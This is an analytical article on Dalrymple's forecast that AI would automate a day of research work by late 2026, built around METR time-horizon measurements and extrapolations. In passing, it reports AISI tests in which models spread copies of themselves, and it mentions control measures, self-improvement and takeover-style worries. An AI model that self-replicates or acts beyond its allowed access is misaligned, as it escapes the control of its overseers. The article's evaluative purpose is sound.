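# David Dalrymple's forecast that AI would automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026

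## What Dalrymple said in January 2026

David Dalrymple is a software engineer and AI safety researcher who often writes as "davidad". In an interview that the Guardian published in January 2026, he predicted that AI systems would be able to automate the equivalent of a full day of research and development work by late 2026, and that AI progress would speed up further as a result. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They watch the automation of research closely because a system that can do its developers' work can help build its successor, which may do that work better.

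When he gave the interview, Dalrymple was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British research funder that operates independently of government, where he ran the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. He had earlier co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a senior engineer at Twitter, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme builds tools for formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. A power grid operator who would not otherwise trust control software written by an AI model might accept it if it came with a checkable proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview on ARIA's site, Dalrymple named a verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect power grids, water systems and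 air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now run over the internet.

### The forecast as the Guardian printed it

In the Guardian article, Dan Milmo paraphrases Dalrymple as believing that AI systems would be able to automate the equivalent of a full day of research and development work by late 2026. The passage quotes Dalrymple directly only on the consequence, "a further acceleration of capabilities". Milmo reports that this would happen because AI would be able to improve itself on the maths and computer science elements of AI development.

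Either of these two predictions could come true without the other. AI might manage a day's research work without the field moving any faster, for instance because researchers lack computing power for their experiments rather than staff. Progress might also speed up for an unrelated reason, such as a large new supply of chips.

The wording is a journalist's, so it would be unwise to rely much on any single word, but two words affect the forecast's meaning. "Able" makes it a claim about capability, so it could come true in one laboratory while most research groups carried on as they were. "Equivalent" suggests an amount of work, which is easier to satisfy than a claim that AI could take a researcher's place from morning to evening. Other outlets soon dropped "equivalent" when they retold the story. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) had AI automating "an entire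 day" of the work. DigiconAsia made a bolder claim than the Guardian by combining the forecast with other parts of the interview, in a sentence that also has AI outcompeting humans in economically vital areas and improving itself faster than regulators can follow.

The original also lacks several details. Milmo reports no probability, and people can say they believe something will happen whether they think it 55% or 95% likely. The forecast includes no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), so there is no agreed place to look up the result. It also includes no success rate, and "able" could describe an AI system that finishes a day's work in half its attempts or one that nearly always finishes. The article doesn't define the day's work either, which could mean writing and debugging code to somebody else's specification or deciding which experiments are worth running.

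### Agents and time horizons

AI agents might automate a full day of research and development work, whereas a chatbot that answers one question at a time does not. An agent is an AI model set up to act over many steps with little or no human help, using tools to do things such as write and run code. For example, an agent asked to make a slow program faster can read the code, find the slow part, rewrite it, run and time the new version, fix whatever broke, and then repeat the process.

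Researchers commonly measure how much work an AI agent can take on by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, introduced the measure. The emptysqua.re article *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives an example of a day-long task. The task is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations onto a graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations at once, and it takes a human specialist about eight hours. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of that length has a time horizon of about eight hours at a 50% success rate.

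The hours always refer to how long a human would take to do the task. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much sooner. An agent may also run all night without making progress and have a horizon of only a few minutes.

Dalrymple does not use the term in the Guardian article, but a "full day" of work invites the comparison. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. The forecast was therefore near the upper limit of what the best-known measure could then register.

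### The argument around it

The forecast is a small part of an interview mostly about time running short. Dalrymple told the Guardian that people should worry about systems able to perform "all of the functions that humans perform" in getting things done, but better. He feared that such systems would outcompete people in every domain where people need to stay dominant to keep control of their civilisation. Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026) reprints the remarks. He thought that within five years machines might do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than humans. He also saw a gap between how AI companies and the public sector understood the coming breakthroughs.

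Given this timetable and the economic pressure to deploy AI, Dalrymple thought scientists were unlikely to learn how to guarantee that an advanced system is reliable before people came to depend on it. He concluded that the next best thing was to control the systems and mitigate the damage, which according to DigiconAsia means measures such as monitoring and restrictions.

The late-2026 forecast adds to the urgency of Dalrymple's argument. If AI could do a day of research within twelve months, and that made the next advance come sooner, five years would start to seem like a long time. But the argument does not depend entirely on the date. Someone who expected the same milestone in 2028 could share nearly all of Dalrymple's worries about preparation, and reaching it in December 2026 would not by itself show that machines will do most paid work by 2031.

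Milmo's article also reports recent findings from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months and that leading models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time. It also found that the most advanced systems could finish some tasks on their own that take an expert over an hour, and that two models succeeded more than 60% of the time in tests of self-replication, or spreading copies of themselves to other machines. Milmo does not present these findings as Dalrymple's reasons for the forecast. Dalrymple gave those reasons elsewhere.

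### What he had said in November 2025

Dalrymple's most useful statement came in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, about five weeks before the Guardian piece. He was explaining why he was changing the direction of his programme. He said that every frontier model (the most advanced of its time) in the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations, he said, and he was responding to a trend across the last four or five models rather than to one surprising release. ARIA illustrated this with a chart of METR's time-horizon data, which it labelled as showing AI's "software R&D capabilities".

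This is the closest Dalrymple's public statements come to defining the forecast. It suggests that when he spoke of a day of research and development, he was thinking of task length as METR measures it, on software tasks. That inference is reasonable but not proven, because ARIA may well have chosen the wording of the chart's label, and the forecast as Milmo reports it does not contain the word "software".

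Dalrymple had also acted on his expectations. Safeguarded AI had been about to choose a machine-learning research team to develop the AI capabilities the programme would need. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected many of those capabilities to "come online soon by default", from the AI companies, without ARIA paying for them. Because this decision affected how the programme spent its budget, it is better evidence of what he believed than a remark to a newspaper. It doesn't establish the date he had in mind, however. In November he spoke of AI systems carrying out "increasingly complex and lengthy R&D tasks" on their own, but gave neither a length nor a deadline.

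### What he has said since

In his later statements, Dalrymple does not quantify the forecast or assess its accuracy, but what he says helps explain its second half, the acceleration.

About three weeks after the interview, Dalrymple argued in *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour on the forum LessWrong, that recursive self-improvement had turned out to be gradual. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and each round makes the next one easier. Dalrymple did not expect this process to run away within days or weeks, as some writers have. Alfour asked him whether current agents would gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the power to override everyone else, if they could also improve themselves unsupervised. Dalrymple answered that they would not, unless their capabilities also improved more broadly. He also wrote that the advance of AI capabilities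 had already gone through a "phase transition" in 2024. That may explain the word "further" in the Guardian quotation, since he seems to have meant another increase in a pace that had already picked up.

*LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, by tutor vals and davidad (Dalrymple's username), took up the same subject on 29 January. In it, Dalrymple was more specific about the mechanism, writing that self-improvement had been going on "for data since 2024" and was "now beginning for algorithms too". Improvement on data works in a loop: a model produces training examples, developers train a better model on them, and the better model produces better examples. Improvement on algorithms would mean AI finding better ways to build and train models, which sounds much like the maths and computer science elements that Milmo mentions.

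These remarks make the second prediction harder to score. In *Have we trained AI to lie to itself?*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode recorded while he still held his ARIA post, Dalrymple dates the start of AI training itself to 2024, when the company Anthropic began using a model's own judgements as a training signal at scale. The programme's makers added a correction saying that Anthropic had pioneered the method in 2022. By Dalrymple's usage, self-improvement was under way well before he made the forecast, so finding examples of it in December 2026 would do little to confirm the prediction. The prediction can still be tested by checking whether self-improvement made AI progress faster.

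In the davidad exchange, Dalrymple also agreed that AI still made too many mistakes to be trusted with critical tasks, and said he would require it to use formal verification tools in critical systems. On the podcast, he warned listeners who think they have made a scientific breakthrough with an AI assistant that they cannot rely on its word, even if it insists it has done all the checks. His forecast may therefore have been about work that an AI could produce but a person would still have to check. The evidence for this is thin, because the warning was meant for ordinary chatbot users, not professional researchers with agents.

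By the end of January, Dalrymple was arguing that AI development should continue, although the Guardian's coverage earlier that month could have made him seem a pessimist who wanted it to stop. He still put the risk at 5–8% and called that unacceptable. But he thought current models understood human values well enough for further self-improvement to do more good than harm, and that stopping now would leave the world exposed to dangerous systems that already existed. "The only way out is through," he told Alfour. This matters a little when weighing his forecast. People who give such warnings are often suspected of exaggerating the speed of AI in order to slow it down, but that suspicion fits him poorly. Wishful thinking might be a more reasonable concern, since by January he was hoping for faster self-improvement.

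He has since stepped down as programme director. ARIA announced that he would become a technical adviser to the programme and that his colleague Nora Ammann would take over as director. In April 2026 he started his own alignment initiative to work on making AI systems act well. By the summer he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022, according to the introduction to *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote that introduction under its own name, and it does not mention the January forecast.

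His old programme has come closer to addressing the question than he has. In May 2026 it published a revised statement of its aims, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, with a footnote about a test called MirrorCode. In that test Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, working on its own, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for analysing biological data, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. That is many times longer than a day, but somebody had already decided what the software should do, which is often not the case when a day of research begins.

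## Four ways to read "a full day of research and development work"

Whether Dalrymple was right depends on what counts as a day of research and development work, and on how often an AI system has to complete one successfully. His forecast can be read as at least four different tests, some much harder than others.

- On the benchmark reading, the forecast holds if an agent succeeds at least half the time on self-contained day-long software or machine-learning tasks.
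- On the reliable reading, it holds if an agent succeeds on the same tasks at least 80% of the time.
- On the delegated-work reading, it holds if agents usually complete the real day-long assignments that researchers hand them, without a human coming to the rescue.
- On the whole-day reading, it holds if AI can do everything in a researcher's day, including choosing what to try and judging the results.

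### What speaks for each reading

Under the benchmark reading, the forecast would be correct if AI reached a measured 50% time horizon of eight hours or more. The words "equivalent" and "able" both fit this reading, and so does Dalrymple's reliance on METR's measurements in November. The main objection is that research and development covers more than METR's tasks do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. The people METR times are skilled, but they start each task without knowing the project, and someone who already knew it would finish sooner.

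An even looser reading would count eight unrelated one-hour jobs as a day's work. METR, however, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The looser reading would also leave Dalrymple with hardly anything to predict. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, though with wide error bars, so one-hour jobs were already well within reach.

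The reliable reading requires an 80% horizon of eight hours. The word "automate" supports this reading, since few people would call a job automated if the machine failed half the time, but "able" sets no such standard. The 80% standard is much harder to meet than the 50% standard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) calculated that if an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Under that assumption, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about two and a half hours.

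Testing the delegated-work reading requires evidence from inside AI companies. Ideally, someone would draw a random sample of day-long assignments and count how many an agent finished without correction. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made a forecast very close to this test in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. It expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full working day for a skilled research engineer at the company who has little background on them.

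Dalrymple's November interview somewhat supports the delegated-work reading. He told ARIA that he wanted tools for "high quality human oversight" of the research tasks AI would carry out, which suggests that people would hand over work and then check it. But "able" doesn't require anyone to have delegated work. This reading is also harder to satisfy than the benchmark reading. Redwood Research guessed that an agent's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks was half its METR horizon, and Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later put the gap at a factor of two or three. By the later estimate, an agent would need a METR horizon of 16 to 24 hours to complete half of its day-long assignments.

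No existing measurement would settle whether the forecast came true under the whole-day reading. A fair test might give an AI system a research area and a computing budget in the morning, then have experienced researchers compare its day's work with a colleague's without knowing which was which. They would have to repeat this over many days. The words "full day" and "research" favour this reading. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also supports it, arguing that researchers often can't tell immediately whether they have succeeded, and have to backtrack or try unconventional approaches. The word "equivalent" counts against it, as does the Guardian's account of self-improvement, which mentions only the maths and computer science elements of AI development.

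The benchmark reading best fits the wording and Dalrymple's own evidence, but the whole-day reading is probably closest to what many Guardian readers pictured.

### A researcher's day, part by part

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. For example, a machine-learning researcher might spend a day testing whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small language model.

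| Part of the day | In this example | Readings that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that data filtering deserves a day | Whole-day |
| Writing code | Building the filter and fixing its bugs | All four |
| Launching and watching runs | Training two small models and restarting one that crashes | All four, though benchmarks seldom include very large runs |
| Reading results | Noticing that the "improvement" came from test questions leaking into the training data | Whole-day; delegated-work if the assignment includes analysis |
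| Deciding what to do next | Dropping the idea or trying it on a larger model | Whole-day |

An agent working on a benchmark task also makes many small decisions about what to try next, but a score shows whether they were good. Choosing the question and deciding whether to pursue the idea are judgement tasks, which no automatic test can grade. The leaked test questions are a difficult case because they raise the score.

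Coding and debugging, the parts of the work that benchmarks test, take up most of the hours in a day. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but quick, and said coding and debugging took up most of their time. If "equivalent of a full day" refers to hours of labour, an agent that only writes and debugs code could do much of a day's work.

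Even among those eight, estimates varied widely. Owen asked what it would mean if AI could complete a well-defined experiment, replacing one component of a language model and measuring the effect. One researcher thought such an AI would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work down further, into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does all of it with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task but a person still corrects its course. The delegated-work reading is therefore closer to level 5 than level 4 for the assignments it covers, and the whole-day reading requires level 5 for everything a researcher does that day.

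### Why experts disagree about which parts matter

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings and came out in the same month as Dalrymple's interview. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to become ARIA's chief executive, was a co-author.

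Toner and colleagues distinguished research engineers, who write code and keep experiments running, from research scientists, who choose hypotheses and interpret surprising results. They also arranged the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warned that evidence of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation.

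The participants disagreed about what would follow from automating the lower rungs. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of the work, with each improvement making the next easier. They would see an agent that passes the benchmark reading as an early stage of rapid progress. Others expected the remaining human work to limit how fast research could go. If AI did 60% of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would be at most two and a half times as fast.

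The workshop considered a third possibility, that people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. This creates a problem for the whole-day reading, because a researcher's day in December 2026 may consist mostly of work that AI could not do in November. The fairest comparison is with a researcher's day in January, when Dalrymple made the forecast.

More data may not end this disagreement. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models struggling to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress attributes this to a lack of general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress attributes it to poor software tools that developers will soon fix. The two sides can also interpret success at coding differently. Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI has become good enough at writing and checking code to automate a major component of AI research.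 A sceptic can accept this and reply that coding came first because it is unusually easy to specify and check.

### Eight one-hour steps

A whole day of work is much harder for an agent than an hour because there are more steps at which it can fail. Suppose a day-long task consists of eight one-hour steps, and the agent must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, its chance of completing the day is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, which is enough under the benchmark reading but not under the reliable one. At 99% per step, the chance is 92%.

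An agent also completes many more days if it can repair its mistakes. If it still gets 95% of steps right at first, but notices and fixes half of its failures, only 2.5% of steps stay wrong and it completes 82% of days. After any repairs, an agent needs to have about 92% of its steps right to pass the benchmark reading and just over 97% to pass the reliable reading.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so success in the morning doesn't change the odds of success in the afternoon. Ord's original model, which fitted METR's data reasonably well, makes much the same assumption. He used it to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't do two days' work as reliably. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

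Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. This also means that agents do worse than Ord's first model predicted on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, which makes the reliable reading harder to reach.

Failures also cluster by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running the model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose failures cluster so strongly that an agent completes every step on 95 days out of 100 and fails at every step on the other five. It still succeeds at 95% of steps, but it completes 95% of days instead of 66%.

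The chance of repairing a mistake also depends on the work. Redwood Research attributes agents' success on very large software projects to their ability to write tests and keep fixing the program until it passes, so that few mistakes are fatal. An agent that misreads an ambiguous graph has no such test to reveal the mistake, and neither does a human researcher. The 82% figure may therefore be too pessimistic for writing code and much too optimistic for interpreting results.

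### The choices a judge has to make

Someone marking the forecast first has to choose a success rate, and neither 50% nor 80% is obviously correct. METR points out that some work, where errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot, is only worth automating if the success rate is 98% or more. But measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which METR doesn't have. An 80% success rate is also demanding by human standards. Ord notes that METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, although METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons.

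The choice of grader can matter as much as the pass mark. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Automatic grading is fine for the benchmark reading and the reliable reading, because both concern tasks that can be graded that way. For delegated work, the best grader is the researcher who has to use the result. An AI company that reports on its own agents has a commercial reason to choose flattering examples.

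Human hints can also turn a failure into a success. After its experiments with large projects, Redwood Research judged that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a lot, because agents made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. A sensible rule is to treat instructions written before the work starts as part of the assignment and any later corrections as outside help. It seems fair to let an agent ask a question, since a new colleague would too.

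Dalrymple's forecast doesn't mention cost, so an AI would count as "able" even if it did the work at great expense. But cost matters for delegated work, because a company has little reason to hand a task to an agent if the agent costs ten times as much as a person. Redwood Research deals with this by giving the AI a budget, including the cost of experiments, that roughly matches what a human would cost.

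A single success would satisfy a literal reading of "able", but it would be weak evidence. An agent that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. The judge should therefore choose the tasks in advance, or sample them at random, and count every attempt.

The choice of field matters too. METR reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, and an agent working only through a computer can't do laboratory chemistry. AI research is the natural field to test because the predicted consequence is that AI would improve itself, although the Guardian's phrase isn't limited to AI.

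Some forecasters avoid most of these choices by using a different kind of milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone doesn't require a success rate or an agreed task length, but it covers only software engineering, and no company is likely to test it directly.

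The judge also needs a deadline. *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI* (Milmo, 2026) appeared in print on 5 January 2026. For a similar forecast, Redwood Research took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, which would make "late 2026" September to December. The forecast therefore expires on 31 December, so a judge in early December can give a final "yes" but only a provisional "no". Evidence may also arrive after the deadline, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and companies often use new models internally before releasing them. A result published in early 2027 should count if the system existed by the deadline.

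### A forecast without a probability

Once the judge has made these choices, Dalrymple's forecast can be judged right or wrong, but nobody can check how well calibrated he is. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with probabilities, and Dalrymple gave only one, without a probability.

The missing probability greatly affects how much credit or blame Dalrymple deserves. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Dalrymple meant 55%, he would score 0.20 for a success and 0.30 for a failure, so the outcome would hardly affect his record. If he meant 95%, he would score almost zero for a success and 0.90 for a failure. Redwood Research had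 the same problem with Anthropic's forecast, whose wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", and used about 50% as a working assumption. Anyone could do the same for Dalrymple, but the score would depend on their guess.

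## Checking the forecast against the trends known in January 2026

Dalrymple deserves more credit for a correct forecast if few people would have expected that outcome when he made it. One way to judge this is to extend the trend measured by January 2026 and see when AI would be able to complete an eight-hour task. The best-known measurements came from METR, so the answer depends on how METR calculates a time horizon.

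### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced its method in March 2025 in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers first collected 170 tasks. The 66 shortest were single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the script from a list of four file names. Another 97 were software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one of the seven, an engineer has to repair a neural network in which somebody has scrambled the numbers that represent words, as METR researcher David Rein describes in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*.

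METR then hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them. When several people succeeded at a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to unusually slow people. If three people take 4, 8 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 9.3. People failed in almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR left those failures out of the timings. Rein acknowledges on AXRP that a qualified person's failure suggests a harder task, but says METR would need many more attempts to use that information well.

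AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, such as the speed of a program, METR set a pass mark based on what people had achieved.

Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The probability that an agent completes a task that takes a skilled human time t is

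p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where H is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight. When t equals H, the two logarithms cancel out and the probability is exactly one half. The 80% horizon works out as H × 2^(−1.39/b), so an agent whose success falls off gradually can have an 80% horizon far shorter than its 50% horizon.

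Claude Opus 4.5 was such an agent. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had reported by early January, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a slope of about 0.41, for which the formula predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon was usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in METR's original paper, but almost eleven times shorter for Opus 4.5. So a model can set a record at 50% without being any more reliable than its predecessors on short tasks.

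### How fast horizons were growing

METR found that the best available horizon had grown roughly exponentially. If it continues to do so, the horizon after m months is

H after m months = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. To find out how long it takes to reach eight hours, count how many times the starting horizon has to double and multiply by d.

Two values of the doubling time d were plausible in January. METR's paper gave 207 days, or about seven months, for leading models since 2019. Models released since 2024 had improved faster. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared the model's result with both a seven-month trend and a more recent four-month trend. The result fell between the two, so it was little evidence of which was right.

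METR had more confidence in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon looks longer, but the time between doublings hardly changes. The estimated date on which AI reaches an eight-hour horizon is less reliable than the growth rate, because an error in today's horizon shifts that date.

On 29 January, more than three weeks after the Guardian published the interview, METR revised its measurements. The revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had been timed completing only five of those 31, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. This weakens the measurements as a test of a forecast about day-long work.

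The revision raised Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 320. The 95% confidence interval, which had run from under two hours to about 21 hours, narrowed to between just under three hours and about 12. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

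This apparent acceleration came from the new tasks rather than a new AI model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 89-day figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the recent pace on one set of tasks, but a different set could have given a noticeably different figure.

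### What the AI Security Institute had measured

The Guardian article included several figures from the AI Security Institute (AISI) that don't describe a single trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws them from two fields, cybersecurity and software engineering.

The eight-month doubling time is for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in code. AISI used METR's method to estimate the length of task that models could complete in half of their attempts. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so the real doubling time may have been shorter.

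The rise from about 10% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks between early 2024 and late 2025 is also for cybersecurity. "Apprentice-level" tasks are those suited to someone with less than a year's experience. They could take ten minutes or a whole afternoon, so the increase can't be converted directly into a time horizon.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. These tasks are closer to the work in Dalrymple's forecast, but AISI gave no doubling time for them.

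AISI also tested whether models could break into a simulated computer network through a long series of steps. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two, even when AISI tested each stage separately. A model that does well on self-contained cyber tasks may therefore be much less capable in a realistic attack, just as a model that does well on coding tasks may struggle with a real research project.

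### When the trends would reach eight hours

These figures allow three simple extrapolations to compare with Dalrymple's forecast. He has not published any such calculation, so they may not reflect how he arrived at it.

The starting point for the 80% horizon is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR reported a horizon of 26 minutes for the model.

| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings to reach eight hours | Date if the trend continued |
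|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5: 4.8 hours, November 2025 | 50% | 0.73 | February 2026 with four-month doublings; April 2026 with seven-month doublings |
| GPT-5: 26 minutes, August 2025 | 80% | 4.2 | About January 2027 with four-month doublings; early 2028 with seven-month doublings |
| AISI's cyber tasks: one hour, mid-2025 | 50% | 3 | Mid-2027 with eight-month doublings |

Under the benchmark reading, the forecast required less than one more doubling of AI's time horizon, which would take about three to five months. Even if the doubling time had slowed to 18 months, the horizon would have reached eight hours by the end of 2026. The result also doesn't depend much on Opus 4.5's exact horizon. The low end of METR's revised confidence interval was 170 minutes, and seven-month doublings from there would still reach eight hours in October 2026.

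Somebody could have made much the same prediction months earlier. In its paper, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. If horizons doubled every seven months from then, they would reach eight hours in July 2026. Read as a claim about the benchmark, Dalrymple's forecast would therefore come true unless progress slowed sharply.

The outcome was much less clear under the reliable reading. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from GPT-5's level, it would reach eight hours almost exactly at the deadline. But starting from GPT-5 favors the forecast, because the 80% horizon hardly improved during the rest of 2025. It was about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 later that month. If it doubled every four months from Opus 4.5's level, it would not reach eight hours until April 2027. To meet the deadline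 from there, it would have had to double about every 3.2 months.

METR's revised figure of 89 days is a little faster than that, so the reliable reading remained possible. However, the figure describes growth in the 50% horizon. METR's original paper found that the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at similar rates over several years, but in the second half of 2025 they plainly did not. There was also reason to doubt that the 80% horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate from about half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) later calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder for AI than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

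METR's expectations in November 2025 were similar. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that OpenAI's models might reach a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, well over a working day, by April 2026 if progress was unusually fast but the trend did not break. It expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, or a little over three hours, unless models became much more robust. Agents would then still fail more than a fifth of the time at day-long tasks such as building an expert player for an unfamiliar board game.

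At the eight-month doubling time in the Guardian article, the cybersecurity trend would not reach eight hours until mid-2027, too late for the forecast, because the three doublings needed would take two years. With a few more months of data, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November estimate had been eight months at both 50% and 80%. If the 50% horizon also doubled every 4.7 months, it would go from one hour in mid-2025 to eight hours around September 2026, most of a year earlier than under the November estimate.

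For delegated work, the answer depends on how far METR's tasks differ from a company's own. If the gap is a factor of two, Redwood Research's lowest estimate, a full day of work would require a METR horizon of 16 hours. The trends would reach that in June 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in late November if it doubled every seven. METR had evidence of a larger gap. When it gave outside contractors a small set of real programming jobs from its own projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

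If a day's work for someone who knows the project takes a newcomer at least five days, the METR horizon would have to reach 40 hours or more. That would happen at the end of November 2026 at the earliest if the horizon doubled every four months, and not until September 2027 if it doubled every seven. At the upper end of METR's range for how much longer newcomers take, it would take until mid-2027 even at the faster rate. The delegated-work reading was therefore plausible in January if a capable new employee could do the assignments in a day, but doubtful if they depended on knowing the project well.

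None of these trends applied to the whole-day reading, because METR and AISI measured tasks that somebody else had chosen and specified.

### What other forecasters expected

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who was working at METR by March, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She thought there was a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Even 15 hours was nearly twice what the benchmark reading required, so she must have thought Dalrymple's forecast very likely to come true on that reading.

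Cotra had reason to be careful, because her review of her predictions for 2025 showed that she had overestimated AI's progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) later explained that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

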